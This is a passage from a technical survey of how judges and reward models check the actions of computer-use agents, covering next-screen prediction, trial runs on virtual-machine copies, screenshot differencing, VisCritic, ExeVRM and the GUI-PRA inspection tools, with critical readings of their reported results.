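| OS-Oracle-7B | Current screenshot; no strict check of the position, according to Lee and colleagues | 310,000 correct and rule-made wrong actions, then reinforcement learning |

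### Predicting the next screen

HiViG's critic and PRO-CUA's judge predict the action's consequence as part of their own reasoning. A separate model, called a world model, can also predict the next screen and give the judge a description or image of it as additional evidence.

Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Next-Screen Prediction*, tested how much these predictions add. They took 3,000 steps from recorded phone tasks and had an agent propose up to three actions for each. For every proposed action, a world model called Code2World-8B wrote code that draws the predicted next screen. They counted a choice as correct if it matched the action in the recording.

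The agent's first choice matched in 43.8% of steps. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the predicted screens and chose among the candidates, the figure rose by 1.7 points, and with Claude Opus 4.8 by 2.5. Opus gained only 1.2 points when it received the same predictions as plain text or as an accessibility tree. Changing the agent's choice helped most often when the predicted screen resembled the real next screen, but nobody can check this before the action runs. The world model's confidence was only slightly better than chance at predicting which changes would help.

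Tang and colleagues then trained a judge to score candidates from the goal, the current screen and the action, without any prediction. It chose the matching action in 50.1% of the steps. They trained a second judge the same way but also gave it the predicted screens. They compared the two by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen matching action scores higher than a randomly chosen action that doesn't match. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge without predictions reached about 0.95, and adding the predictions changed this by −0.0003 in one set of candidates and +0.0005 in another, neither of which is distinguishable from zero.

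The result applies to correctness measured as a match with the recorded action. That match depends on what a competent user would do on the current screen, and a trained judge may need only that screen to work it out. The label doesn't depend on whether the software responds, so correctly predicting that an action will have no effect would earn no credit. Predictions could still help a judge that has to decide whether the software responds.

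### Trying the action on a copy

The weak results could be due to the world model predicting the wrong screens. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by giving the judge the true next screens.

The agent works in a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer. At each step the agent proposes three actions. The system saves the machine's memory and disk, restores them in three copies, and performs one of the actions in each. The judge compares the resulting screenshots and picks an action, which the system then performs on the original machine. When the researchers later compared the copies with the original, fewer than 1% of the states differed, mostly because of changes on web pages such as new advertisements.

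The copies can also run for two or three steps, with the agent choosing how to continue in each. For comparison, the judge received either no information about the future or text predictions from a world model. In some runs, the agent and the judge also had a tutorial for the task. The table gives success rates on 360 OSWorld tasks with Qwen3-VL-32B as both agent and judge, for limits of 15 and 50 actions.

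| What the judge sees of the future | No tutorial, 15 | No tutorial, 50 | Tutorial, 15 | Tutorial, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.8% | 47.4% | 51.7% | 57.4% |
| Text prediction, one step | 44.2% | 48.2% | 47.8% | 54.0% |
| Text prediction, two steps | 44.9% | 49.4% | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| True screens, one step | 44.7% | 46.8% | 49.4% | 57.5% |
| True screens, two steps | 48.0% | 50.6% | 51.6% | 57.7% |

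With a tutorial, the true screens did not significantly improve success, even when the judge could look three steps ahead. Nguyen and colleagues found the same with two other models and on a second benchmark of scientific software. Without a tutorial, looking two steps ahead raised success by 4.2 points at the shorter limit and 3.2 at the longer one. Looking one step ahead changed it by +0.9 and −0.6 points, which is within the variation between runs.

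This is surprising, because the judge ranks actions such as "click the red button" before another model turns them into coordinates. The screenshots from the copies were therefore the judge's only evidence of where a click would land. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the main problem is how the judge uses the future screens. They had Gemini 3.8 Flash sort 2,116 failed runs by cause, all from runs in which the true screens were available. Most often, the agent and the judge misjudged whether the task was complete. Next most often, the judge didn't recognise which action made progress, and it often chose one that had already failed.

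The true future screens did help when the effect was obvious and the agent had little time to recover. One task was to travel to Neptune in Celestia, an astronomy program, within five actions. The tutorial suggested pressing G, double-clicking or right-clicking, and all three looked reasonable given the tutorial and the current screen. Without the future screens, the judge chose G, which didn't work because the keyboard focus was in the wrong place, and the agent ran out of actions. The future screens showed that only the right-click opened a menu with the needed command, and with them the agent finished in four actions.

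These are again task success rates, and they may understate how much the judge's verdicts improved. An agent that makes a harmless mistake sees the result one step later and can try something else, so catching the mistake in advance may save only one action. The judges also were not trained to read future screens, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest that such training might help.

Testing actions on a copy only partly solves the problem of irreversible actions. If the agent deletes a local file, the system can discard the copy. But the copies have a network connection, and restoring a virtual machine can't recall an email sent from it. To rule on such an action beforehand, a judge still depends on the current screen and a prediction of the action's effect.

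## Comparing the screen before and after an action

Once the harness has performed an action, the judge can compare screenshots from before and after it instead of predicting the effect. In the invented example of 100 "tap Save" steps, the earlier screenshots show where the buttons were, which reveals the 4 taps on Cancel. The later ones show the 8 forms that did not respond to the tap and the 6 error dialogs. A judge that never misread a screenshot could catch all 18 failures.

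Judges do misread before-and-after screenshots. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents*, studied a desktop agent whose judge received both screenshots and the intended action, and gave its verdict in one pass. They traced 61 of the agent's 223 failed runs to wrong verdicts. In 43 of the 61, the judge was mistaken about what had changed on the screen. In the other 18, it identified the changes correctly but drew the wrong conclusion. Most of the 61 runs took place in LibreOffice's spreadsheet, presentation and word processing programs, where the only sign that a click worked may be that the text cursor has moved.

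### Why subtracting pixels is not enough

A simple program can find every difference between two screenshots. It subtracts the brightness of each pixel in the first image from the brightness of the same pixel in the second:

D(x, y) = |after(x, y) − before(x, y)|

If D is zero everywhere, the screen is unchanged and the action was probably a no-op. But screens also change for reasons unrelated to the action, such as a clock advancing, an animation playing or an advertisement rotating. The browser may also draw the same text slightly differently, because it smooths the edges of letters or shifts them by a fraction of a pixel. D can therefore be nonzero even when the tap on Save had no effect on the form.

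Ignoring small differences doesn't solve the problem, because the size of a change is a poor measure of its importance. When a clock goes from 10:03 to 10:04 or a contact counter goes from 3 to 4, about the same number of pixels change, but only the counter's change is evidence that the app saved the contact.

In *Beyond Pixel Diffs*, Zhang, Le and colleagues (2026) measured this weakness in website testing, where developers compare screenshots of a page before and after editing its code. They built 9,906 pairs of screenshots, each with one change that was either meaningful, such as a missing button, or noise, such as a slightly different margin. They then compared pixel subtraction with models that describe the difference between two images in a sentence.

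| Method | Noise ignored | Meaningful changes reported |
|---|---|---|
| Exact pixel comparison | 0% | 100% |
| Pixel comparison with a tolerance | 6.7% | 97.9% |
| Four models trained on such pairs | 86–97% | 94–96% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, no special training | 21.6% | 79.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, no special training | 99.6% | 65.7% |

The result in the first row was almost inevitable, since the researchers made each noise pair by altering the page. The second row is more informative because the tolerance was supposed to filter out rendering noise but filtered out very little. The last two models are old, but their results show that a general vision-language model can fail by reporting noise or by overlooking real changes.

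The trained models can't judge an agent as they are, because Zhang and colleagues count updated dates, usernames and counters as noise. That makes sense for a developer checking whether an edit broke the page. But when an agent has just put an item in a shopping cart, the cart's counter may be the best evidence available. A judge therefore has to take the action into account when deciding which changes matter.

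### Pixel differences as a guide for the judge

Ma and colleagues still subtract pixels, but only to show a vision-language model where to look. Their method, Evidence-First Reflection, has three steps:

1. A program finds the regions that differ, discards tiny specks and the top status bar, and merges regions that are close together. It draws numbered red boxes around them on both screenshots and a blue circle where the agent clicked.
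2. The model describes what changed in each box and labels the change as relevant or as noise. It receives the action as "click at (519, 232)", without the agent's intention, so that it describes what happened and not what the agent expected.
3. The program removes the boxes labelled as noise. The model then receives the cleaned screenshots, its own descriptions and the intended action, and decides whether the action succeeded.

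In one example, an agent clicked "By date" in Chrome's browsing history. The program found five changed regions, which contained the mouse pointer, the web address, the selected view, a message in the middle of the page and the taskbar clock. The model discarded the clock and approved the click based on the new address, view and message.

The method raised the accuracy of step-level verdicts from 80.4% to 87.5%, according to the researchers' own annotations. Each judge guided its own runs, so the two figures don't cover the same steps. With the method, wrong verdicts accounted for 27 of 199 failed runs. The extra model call made each step about 31% slower on OSWorld.

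An ablation on OSWorld shows which parts affected the agent's task success rate:

| Version of the judge | Task success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary judge, one pass | 37.9% |
| Boxes, one pass | 38.1% |
| Separate description, no boxes | 42.1% |
| Boxes and separate description | 44.8% |
| Both, with the intention revealed in step 2 | 43.5% |
| Both, but no screenshots in step 3 | 34.3% |

Adding the boxes alone helped the agent complete only one more task out of 361. Most of the improvement came from making the model describe the changes before it judged them, and the boxes helped once it did. In the last row, where the final verdict relied on written descriptions of the changes, the agent did worse than with an ordinary judge that saw the screenshots, even though the descriptions came from a model that had seen both images. But a list of changes leaves out everything that stayed the same,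 so a text-only judge given a full description of the new screen might do better.

### How VisCritic compares two screenshots

VisCritic, Qian's system, compares the screenshots without first describing them in text. An image encoder divides each screenshot into small squares (patches) and turns each patch into a list of numbers (features). The same encoder processes both screenshots, so their features are comparable. Training can make the features more sensitive to meaningful differences, such as a different button, than to slight differences in how the browser draws the same button.

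The system first subtracts the features of each patch i:

ΔF(i) = F_after(i) − F_before(i)

The change magnitude M is the length of this difference, calculated as the square root of the sum of its squared components:

M(i) = ‖ΔF(i)‖

A softmax then converts the magnitudes into attention weights that add up to 1, with the largest changes receiving the most weight:

α(i) = exp(M(i) / β) / Σ exp(M(j) / β)

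The sum in the denominator runs over all patches j. The system learns the value of β during training, and a smaller β concentrates the weight on fewer patches. Finally, the weighted differences add up to one summary of the change:

v = Σ α(i) ΔF(i)

Suppose a screen has only four patches with two features each, and β is 1. The agent taps Save, the form closes and the clock advances. All the numbers are invented.

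| Patch | Before | After | ΔF | M | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | (1.0, 0.2) | (1.1, 0.2) | (0.1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Save button | (2.0, 1.0) | (1.0, 1.0) | (−1.0, 0) | 1.0 | 0.11 |
| Form fields | (0.5, 3.0) | (2.3, 0.6) | (1.8, −2.4) | 3.0 | 0.81 |
| Background | (0, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.04 |

The form fields get 81% of the weight, and v is about (1.35, −1.94). If the app had not responded to the tap and only the clock had changed, the weights would be almost equal, between 0.24 and 0.27, and v would be about (0.01 × 2.7, 0), or (0.03, 0). In this system, a no-op produces a v close to zero.

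Suppose the tap has no effect on the app, but an advertisement appears in the fourth patch, with a difference of (0, 3). The advertisement gets 87% of the weight and v becomes about (0, 2.6). The softmax weights patches only by the size of their change, so the rest of the system has to identify the advertisement as irrelevant.

That is the task of the critic head, which combines the visual differences with the text of the action and the user's instruction:

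z = Pool(CrossAttn(ΔF, text)) + Pool(SpatialAttn(ΔF))

In the first term, each patch difference takes in information from the parts of the text that seem relevant to it. In the second, the patches exchange information. "Pool" averages the patches using the weights α. The head uses the separate patch differences, while v is used mainly in an early stage of training.

Three small neural networks turn z into the outputs. The first ends in a sigmoid and gives the probability of success, the second ends in a hyperbolic tangent and gives the progress score, and the third ends in a softmax over five labels: success, no-op, wrong target, page error and timeout. For the successful tap, the first two networks might produce raw scores of 2.2 and 0.4, which become a success probability of 0.90 and a progress score of 0.38. If the probability falls below 0.5, the agent can try again or go back.

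Because of the subtraction in the formula for z, every ΔF is zero when the two screenshots are identical, and the outputs depend only on the text. The judge can then detect that nothing happened, but it can't use the Save button's appearance to tell whether the button was inactive or the tap missed it.

### Training labels made by rule

Qian trained VisCritic on about 202,000 examples from existing recordings of web and phone tasks, without new human labels. Steps from successful runs served as correct examples. The wrong examples came from four rules:

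- **Wrong action.** The two screenshots stay the same, but a random action from the same run replaces the real one.
- **Wrong result.** A screenshot from a different run replaces the one from after the action.
- **No-op.** The two screenshots are almost identical, with a structural similarity above 0.98 on a scale where 1 means identical.
- **Failed run.** The step comes after the point where a failed run seems to depart from the most similar successful one.

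These rules save effort in training, but each can produce wrong or unhelpful labels. A successful run may contain useless taps, which the rules still label as correct. A screenshot from another run may show a different app, so it is much easier to reject than the result of a tap that landed one button too far left. The similarity rule could label a click that only moved a text cursor as a no-op. Qian compared the error types from these rules with 500 manually labelled cases and found 81.4% agreement.

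The progress labels are even cruder. In a successful run of T steps, step t gets the label (t + 1) / T, regardless of what the step accomplished. A useless tap near the end therefore gets a higher label than an essential tap near the beginning.

In the first phase of training, the encoder learns to match each v with the text of the action that caused the change, and to focus its attention near the action's coordinates. This may teach it to give less weight to an advertisement elsewhere on the screen. In the second phase, the whole system learns to predict the three labels.

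### VisCritic against a text critic

Qian tested whether the images helped by giving the same critic head three kinds of evidence. The text critic received descriptions of the expected changes, the pixel critic the raw pixel differences, and VisCritic its learned features. The table gives their F1 scores on held-out steps from AndroidWorld and Mind2Web, a benchmark of web tasks.

| Kind of step | Text critic | Pixel critic | VisCritic |
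|---|---|---|---|
| Purely visual changes | 58.3 | 71.6 | 84.3 |
| Semantic changes | 74.1 | 63.8 | 85.6 |
| No-ops | 62.7 | 78.4 | 84.2 |
| Overall | 66.2 | 70.5 | 84.6 |

Purely visual changes include a highlighted button or a switched icon, and semantic changes include opening a new page. The pixel critic is within 6 points of VisCritic on no-ops, where it mostly has to detect that little has changed. It is 22 points behind on semantic changes, because almost every pixel differs when a new page opens, whether or not it is the right page.

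The text critic's descriptions covered only the expected changes, so its low scores are weak evidence about judges that read a full description or accessibility tree of the new screen. Model size is a less likely explanation for the gap between the text critic and VisCritic. VisCritic has about 13 billion parameters, including 6 billion in an image encoder that the text critic lacks, but a version with a much smaller encoder still reached an F1 of 80.3 on AndroidWorld.

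The source of the test labels is a more serious uncertainty. Qian's main text doesn't explain how the test steps were labelled, and the public version of the paper lacks the supplement it cites for details. If the labels came from the same rules as the training data, the test partly measures how well each critic learned those rules. This would favour the two visual critics, particularly on no-ops, because only they can detect how similar two screenshots are.

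The no-op scores are also unclear. If that row covered only no-ops and successful actions were the positives, there would be no true positives and F1 could not be 84.2. Either the category also includes other steps, or F1 is defined differently there. As of October 2026, there appears to be no public code or independent replication that could settle these points.

In a separate comparison on AndroidWorld, VisCritic had an F1 of 85.2 for recognising successful actions, against 70.4 for *GUI-PRA*, which Qian reimplemented with a 7B model. This comparison has the same problem with unexplained labels.

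### What the task results add

Qian also attached VisCritic to several agents, which could retry or recover when it rejected an action. The agent built on Qwen2.5-VL produced these results, which are task success rates except on Mind2Web, where they are the share of successful steps:

| Benchmark | No judge | *GUI-PRA* | GUI-Critic-R1 | VisCritic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web | 47.3% | 50.1% | 51.8% | 54.1% |
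| AndroidWorld | 24.6% | 27.0% | 28.2% | 29.8% |
| OSWorld | 14.2% | 16.3% | 17.4% | 17.1% |
| WebArena | 22.8% | 24.9% | 26.5% | 29.4% |

VisCritic's clearest gain in whole-task success is on WebArena, a set of 812 web tasks, where it led the next best judge by 2.9 points. No training data came from WebArena or OSWorld.

Qian tested only 34 held-out tasks on AndroidWorld, so the 1.6-point lead over GUI-Critic-R1 amounts to about half a task per run. The p-value is about 0.08, so if the two judges were equally good, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The reported 29.8% is also puzzling, because the average of three runs on 34 pass-or-fail tasks has to be a multiple of 1/102, and the closest possible values are 29.4% and 30.4%. Partial credit or repeated tasks could explain this, but Qian mentions neither.

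The ablations used the same 34 tasks with another agent, ShowUI. Replacing the learned features with pixel differences lowered ShowUI's success rate from 24.8% to 21.2%. That is a loss of about one task, so the F1 scores are better evidence for preferring learned features.

GUI-Critic-R1 won on OSWorld by about one task out of 369. Qian suggests that textual checks may have an advantage on desktops, where screens contain a lot of text. But GUI-Critic-R1 also uses images of the screen, so its win is poor evidence for judging without them, and the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

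### Small changes, moving screens and late results

Some of VisCritic's limitations come from the encoder. In Qian's example, a counter changes from 3 to 4. The digit fills a tiny part of the screen, and the patches that contain it may have nearly the same features before and after. M is then small and the softmax gives the change little weight, although the digit may be the only sign that the app saved the contact. A judge that reads text could be asked to check the counter, but it must first identify the counter as relevant. For text edits, *EchoPath* prompts the judge to look for missing or extra characters and signs of unsaved work, even if the requested words are visible.

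Animations and advertisements cause large changes on the screen that draw attention away from the result of the action. Learned features reduce this interference but don't remove it. Qian also reports that extreme changes in screen size or resolution remain difficult.

When an app loads late, the second screenshot can miss the action's effect. Suppose the app needs three seconds to save the contact, but the harness takes its second screenshot after one second. The two images look the same, so the judge reports a no-op and the agent taps Save again. The second tap may create a duplicate contact or land on whatever has replaced the button. In one task from *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026), a test of how well models understand changes on a desktop, the model must identify an action from frames taken one second before and after it. A fixed one-second delay suits most clicks but is too short for a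 slow save.

Waiting longer would help, but it would slow down every step. *EchoPath* includes "progressed" and "pending" statuses, so the judge doesn't have to call an unfinished action a failure. A document viewer that has opened but is still loading counts as progress, for example. These statuses help less if the app shows no loading sign, since an unchanged screen counts as blocked.

Ma and colleagues use a different rule for unchanged screens. In their prompt, they note that a correct click may occasionally have no visible effect, for example when the agent picks a colour before drawing, and they let the judge assume success in such cases. This avoids pointless retries, but the judge could also accept a click that did nothing. Two identical screenshots can't show which rule is right, because some changes never appear on the screen.

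### From two screenshots to a whole recording

A longer record can show a result that appears late, or a mistake that only matters several steps later. In *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a judge called ExeVRM on whole recordings. It receives the user's instruction and a video, but none of the agent's thoughts or actions, so a false claim of success there can't affect its verdict. It judges the whole task and can give the time range in which the first error occurred.

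The video contains one screenshot taken after each action, played at one frame per second, so it doesn't capture a message that appears and vanishes between two screenshots. If there are more than 100 frames, the judge receives an evenly spaced selection, which could leave out the decisive step.

High-resolution screenshots take up a lot of memory, so the system discards image patches in two ways. Within a frame, it removes large uniform areas such as an empty background. Across frames, it removes a patch if it is almost identical to the last version kept at the same position. The system therefore keeps an unchanging toolbar only once but still keeps a menu that opens in the seventh frame. In a test with a 4B model, removing only repeated patches gave 80.3% accuracy and removing only uniform areas gave 77.6%, which suggests that removing uniform areas sometimes discards useful detail.

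The 8B version of ExeVRM reached 84.7% accuracy on 789 recordings, about half of them successful. It approved 87.7% of the successful runs, and these figures imply that it rejected about 82% of the failed ones. The accuracy varied with the source of the recordings:

| Recordings | ExeVRM 8B | Seed-2.0 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents on Ubuntu | 82.5% | 85.1% | 82.5% |
| People on Ubuntu | 84.0% | 77.2% | 74.0% |
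| Mac and Windows | 89.0% | 81.0% | 74.5% |
| Android | 83.5% | 78.0% | 74.5% |
| All | 84.7% | 80.3% | 75.0% |

The first row matters most for judging agents, and ExeVRM has no advantage there. The other rows come from collections of mostly successful recordings, so Song and colleagues had to create failures for them. They showed GPT-5.2 a successful recording and had it write a plausible instruction that the recording did not fulfil. Unlike the other two models, ExeVRM was trained on failures of this kind. Recognising that a recording doesn't match an instruction is useful, but it is a different skill from noticing that a tap on Save had no effect. The first row is also limited, because its recordings cover only ten tasks.

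Song and colleagues argue that a full recording is better evidence than one or two screenshots. In their comparison, ExeVRM was far more accurate than judges that saw only the last screenshot, or the first and last. But those judges had no special training, and the test sets seem to differ. On Mac and Windows, the accuracy, precision and recall of those judges are consistent only if about three quarters of the recordings were successes, while ExeVRM's figures imply that half were. The comparison therefore can't show how much the additional frames contributed.

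The evidence for sharper images is better because it compares trained versions of the same model. When Song and colleagues raised the resolution from 360 to 720 lines and discarded redundant patches to make room, the 8B model's accuracy rose from 81.5% to 84.7%. The share of successful runs it approved rose from 80.5% to 87.7%, probably because small text and other local changes became easier to see.

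The researchers scored each predicted time range by dividing its overlap with the labelled range by the total time the two ranges span. If the judge places the first error between seconds 10 and 14 and the labelled range is 12 to 16, the overlap is 2 seconds out of 6, for a score of 0.33. ExeVRM scored higher than the other models on this measure. In recordings of up to 100 frames, each second of video corresponds to one action, so a precise range points to a few suspicious steps. It doesn't give a verdict on each action or mark any errors after the first.

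## Giving the judge tools to parse and inspect the screen

A judge with the right screenshot can still overlook the detail that decides the verdict if that detail is tiny or the screen contains several similar items. Some judges can therefore use separate tools to list everything on the screen, locate a particular element and enlarge a region before they give a verdict. The main example is *GUI-PRA*, which Xiong and colleagues published in two quite different versions, in 2025 and 2026.

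### Why a judge overlooks small details

Like VisCritic, most vision-language models divide a screenshot into small squares and turn each into a unit of input called a token. In Molmo2, an open model, each image token covers 28 × 28 pixels (Clark, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *MolmoPoint*). A phone screenshot of 1,080 × 2,400 pixels would therefore take up about 3,300 tokens. A small checkbox may fit inside one square, so only one of those tokens would show whether it is ticked. If the system shrinks the screenshot first to save memory, the checkbox loses even more detail.

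A judge can confuse similar items even when it can read all of them. *OmniParser for Pure Vision Based GUI Agent* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with a phone screen showing seven alarms, each with its own switch. Asked to pick the switch for the 7:30 alarm, GPT-4V picked the wrong one. GPT-4V is an old model, but a judge has the same task when it checks whether an agent's tap landed on the right row of a list.

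### Three tools and what they return

The 2026 version of *GUI-PRA* has three tools, of which the 2025 version had the first two.

| Tool | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| OmniParser | A screenshot | The screenshot with numbered boxes, and a list of the text and icons in them |
| Point | A screenshot and a description, such as "Icon 'Gmail'" | Coordinates, and the screenshot with a red star at that position |
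| Zoom | A screenshot and the name of a region | A crop of that region |

OmniParser is a screen parser, a tool that turns a screenshot into a list of text, icons and their positions. It combines three models. A detector draws boxes around elements that look clickable, a text recogniser finds and reads the words, and a captioner describes the likely function of each cropped icon, such as "Settings" for a gear wheel. The program then removes boxes that overlap by more than 90% and numbers the rest.

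The written list matters as much as the boxes. Lu and colleagues gave GPT-4V 112 short instructions, such as "click on the minimize button", and asked for the number of the matching box. It was right 70.5% of the time with only the numbered boxes on the image, and 93.8% of the time when it also had the list. On screens with more than 40 boxes, the list raised its accuracy from 62% to 90%. Every instruction referred to an element that OmniParser had already detected, so the test doesn't count the elements OmniParser missed.

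The 2025 *GUI-PRA* uses the second version of the parser. Lu, Dhome-Casanova and colleagues report in *OmniParser V2* that it detects small elements more accurately and has 60% lower latency. In their test on ScreenSpot-Pro, a benchmark of tiny targets on high-resolution screens, GPT-4o scored 0.8% without the parser and 39.6% with it.

The Point tool locates a single element from a description. It runs on Molmo-7B-D, a model from *Molmo and PixMo* (Deitke, Clark and colleagues, 2024) that writes coordinates as text on a scale from 0 to 100. If Save is at pixel (905, 88) on the phone screen above, the correct output is about (83.8, 3.7). *GUI-PRA* converts the output back to pixels and draws the star there. Unlike HiViG's marker, which is placed at the agent's coordinates, the star shows the tool's estimate of the described element's location, so the judge still has to compare it with the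 tap.

Newer models are better at pointing. On ScreenSpot-Pro, Clark and colleagues report 30.4% for Molmo2-8B, 61.1% for their own interface model, MolmoPoint-GUI-8B, and 72.7% for Gemini-3-Pro. The same three models score between 89% and 94% on ScreenSpot-V2, an easier test. A Save button on a phone form should therefore be much easier to locate than a tiny toolbar icon in professional desktop software.

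Zooming helps because it spreads the same detail over more tokens. Suppose a checkbox is 48 pixels wide and the system halves the size of the screenshot before the judge receives it. The checkbox is then 24 pixels wide and can fit in one 28-pixel square. If the tool instead crops the area around the checkbox from the original screenshot and doubles its size, the checkbox is 96 pixels wide and covers the area of about 12 squares. The tool must crop the original because enlarging the shrunken copy would not restore the lost detail.

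All three tools work from a screenshot that the judge already has. In the formula for the best possible accuracy, X is everything the judge receives. If f(X) is the output of a tool that works only from X, then

P(correct | X, f(X)) = P(correct | X)

so the ceiling doesn't move. In the invented example of 100 "tap Save" steps, a judge with the screenshot from before the tap can be at most 90% accurate, with or without tools. What the tools can do is bring a real judge, which misreads things, closer to that ceiling.

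### The loop in GUI-PRA

*GUI-PRA* needs no training of its own. It is a set of prompts and tools around an existing vision-language model, and it runs before every action:

1. The agent proposes several actions. In the 2025 experiments it generated eight candidates, each from a different random seed.
2. The system prepares the background for the verdict. The 2025 version shortens the history, and the 2026 version writes criteria for the current screen.
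3. The model summarises what it knows, works out what evidence is missing and chooses a tool.
4. The system runs the tool and adds the output to the evidence. If the model still can't judge the action, it returns to step 3.
5. The model stops when it considers the evidence sufficient. The 2025 version allows at most two rounds of tool selection.
6. The judge scores each candidate from 0 to 10, and the harness performs the one with the highest score.

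The 2026 version adds two inputs to the formula for best-of-N selection, the criteria and the tool results:

a(t) = argmax over the candidates of PRM(goal, current screen, history, candidate, criteria, tool results)

In both versions of the paper, the standard judge's formula already included the current screen. In the 2026 experiments, the standard judge could also receive screenshots of up to five recent steps. Comparing it with *GUI-PRA* therefore tests active inspection against a single look. The comparison can't show whether images are better than text, because both judges have images.

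### "Tap Save" with tools

As an invented example, suppose the contact form is complete and the agent proposes three actions: tapping at (905, 88), tapping at (968, 88), and declaring the task finished. The agent describes both taps as "tap Save".

The judge starts with two criteria: the tap has to land on an active Save button, and the task is finished only when the app has saved the contact. It can't tell from the screenshot which coordinates belong to Save, so it calls OmniParser. The list includes these two entries:

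| Box | Text | Horizontal range | Vertical range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Save | 870–940 | 60–115 |
| 5 | Cancel | 945–1,000 | 60–115 |

The first tap falls inside box 4 and the second inside box 5. The parser's output shows where Save is but not whether the button is active, because the parser reads the word "Save" even when it is greyed out. The judge zooms in on the top of the screen, sees that the button has its normal colour and stops inspecting the screen. It gives the first tap a 9, the tap on Cancel a 1 and the declaration a 0, and the harness performs the first tap.

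If the form is still loading and doesn't respond to the tap, the judge has approved an action that did nothing, and none of the tools could have shown this from the earlier screenshot. The judge can see the failure at the next step, when a new screenshot shows the form still open. It should then reject a declaration that the task is finished and approve another tap on Save.

*GUI-PRA* therefore uses the results of earlier actions to score the one the agent proposes next. It never goes back to correct the 9. This is enough for guiding an agent, since only the next action can still change. In training, a useless tap would keep its high reward unless the developer added a separate check after execution.

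The arrangement also helps with the last save of a task, which no later step in the transcript can confirm. In *GUI-PRA*, the judge has to approve the action of declaring the task finished, and it sees the screen from after the save tap when it decides.

### From memory to written criteria

According to the 2025 version, judges fail to keep track of changes in the interface and lose track of important information in long histories. The 2026 version replaces the point about interface changes with "Visual Ambiguity", its term for details that a single look leaves unclear.

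OmniParser and Point each analyze one screenshot without comparing it with an earlier one. The judge can use them to identify what is on the screen now, but it has to work out by itself what the last action changed.

The 2025 version used a memory to handle long histories. Once the history exceeded five steps, a model determined how many of the most recent steps were still relevant and kept those word for word. It condensed everything earlier into one sentence. This saves space, but the judge loses any detail the summary omits, such as a failed attempt ten steps ago.

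The 2026 version centres on criteria instead. Xiong and colleagues distil general principles of verification from experience, and the system turns them into specific criteria for each screen. One principle might be that filling in a form does not save it. For the contact app, the criterion could be that the form must close and the new name must appear in the list. The criteria also guide how the model uses its tools, because it now looks for the evidence each criterion requires.

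### Task success in the 2025 version

The first experiments used small agents with much larger judges. The table gives task success rates on AndroidWorld and on Mobile-MiniWoB++, a collection of short artificial tasks on crowded screens.

| Benchmark | Agent | Judge | No judge | Standard judge | *GUI-PRA* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | Qwen2.5-VL, 72B | 11.64% | 18.97% | 21.12% |
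| AndroidWorld | InternVL3, 8B | InternVL3, 78B | 6.03% | 9.48% | 15.09% |
| AndroidWorld | InternVL, 8B | Qwen2.5-VL, 72B | 6.90% | 18.10% | 18.10% |
| Mobile-MiniWoB++ | Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | Qwen2.5-VL, 72B | 38.04% | 47.82% | 57.61% |
| Mobile-MiniWoB++ | InternVL3, 8B | InternVL3, 78B | 39.13% | 36.96% | 42.39% |

With Qwen2.5-VL on AndroidWorld, *GUI-PRA* beat the standard judge by 2.15 points. The percentages fit 232 attempts, two at each of the benchmark's 116 tasks, which would mean 49 successes instead of 44. All five additional successes came from tasks of medium difficulty. *GUI-PRA* gained nothing in the third row, where the agent and the judge came from different model families. The gains on Mobile-MiniWoB++ were larger, at 9.79 and 5.43 points, as one would expect if tools help most on crowded screens.

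Xiong and colleagues also tested the system with one part removed at a time, using Qwen2.5-VL on AndroidWorld. The number of successes can be calculated from the reported percentages.

| Version | Success rate | Successes in 232 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Complete *GUI-PRA* | 21.12% | 49 |
| Without OmniParser | 18.97% | 44 |
| Without Point | 18.53% | 43 |
| Without memory | 17.24% | 40 |
| Standard judge | 18.97% | 44 |

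Without the Point tool, *GUI-PRA* did slightly worse than the standard judge. Xiong and colleagues conclude that a judge designed to verify its hypotheses becomes miscalibrated when it can't. That may be true, but the two scores differ by only one attempt. Removing the memory, which is unrelated to inspecting the screen, caused the largest loss.

Better instructions in the *GUI-PRA* prompt could also account for some of the gain. The standard judge's prompt is short and gives the scoring range as 0 to 100 in one place and 0 to 10 in another. The *GUI-PRA* prompt is far more detailed. It includes instructions not to reward an action just because it matches the agent's reasoning, to penalise repetition, and to check that the task is really complete before approving an ending. In the 2025 ablation, Xiong and colleagues removed each tool separately but never both at once, so the results don't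 show how well the new prompt works without tools.

### Task success and cost in the 2026 version

The 2026 experiments answer that question better. With Qwen3-VL on AndroidWorld, the success rates were:

| Judge | Task success rate |
|---|---|
| Standard judge | 49.57% |
| *GUI-PRA* without tools | 50.00% |
| Complete *GUI-PRA* | 54.74% |

Without the tools, *GUI-PRA* was only 0.43 points better than the standard judge, so the rest of the system did little by itself. Adding the tools raised success by another 4.74 points. This is the best evidence in either version that inspecting the screen helps an agent. On Mobile-MiniWoB++, *GUI-PRA* reports a 6.5-point improvement over standard judges for the Qwen-VL models.

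A system that uses tools also does more computation, which can improve results even without tools, for example through repeated sampling. Xiong and colleagues tested this explanation and found that repeated sampling did not close the gap, so the tools seem to contribute something that extra attempts do not.

The gain is still small for a test of this size. The 2026 percentages exactly fit 232 attempts. If that is also the number used here, the complete system succeeded 127 times and the standard judge 115 times. If all the attempts were independent and the two judges equally good, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. But the attempts are not independent, because both judges faced the same tasks, and a task-by-task comparison could show more clearly whether the gain is real.

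Using the tools adds 6.7 seconds to each step, or more than two minutes over a task of 20 actions. Most of that time is probably spent on screens where the right action was obvious. A developer could save time by inspecting the screen only before risky actions such as payments or deletions. The 2025 version can't do this as designed, because its prompt requires at least one tool call every time.

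### Accuracy of the verdicts

To measure the verdicts directly, Xiong and colleagues used the phone portion of OS-Critic Bench.

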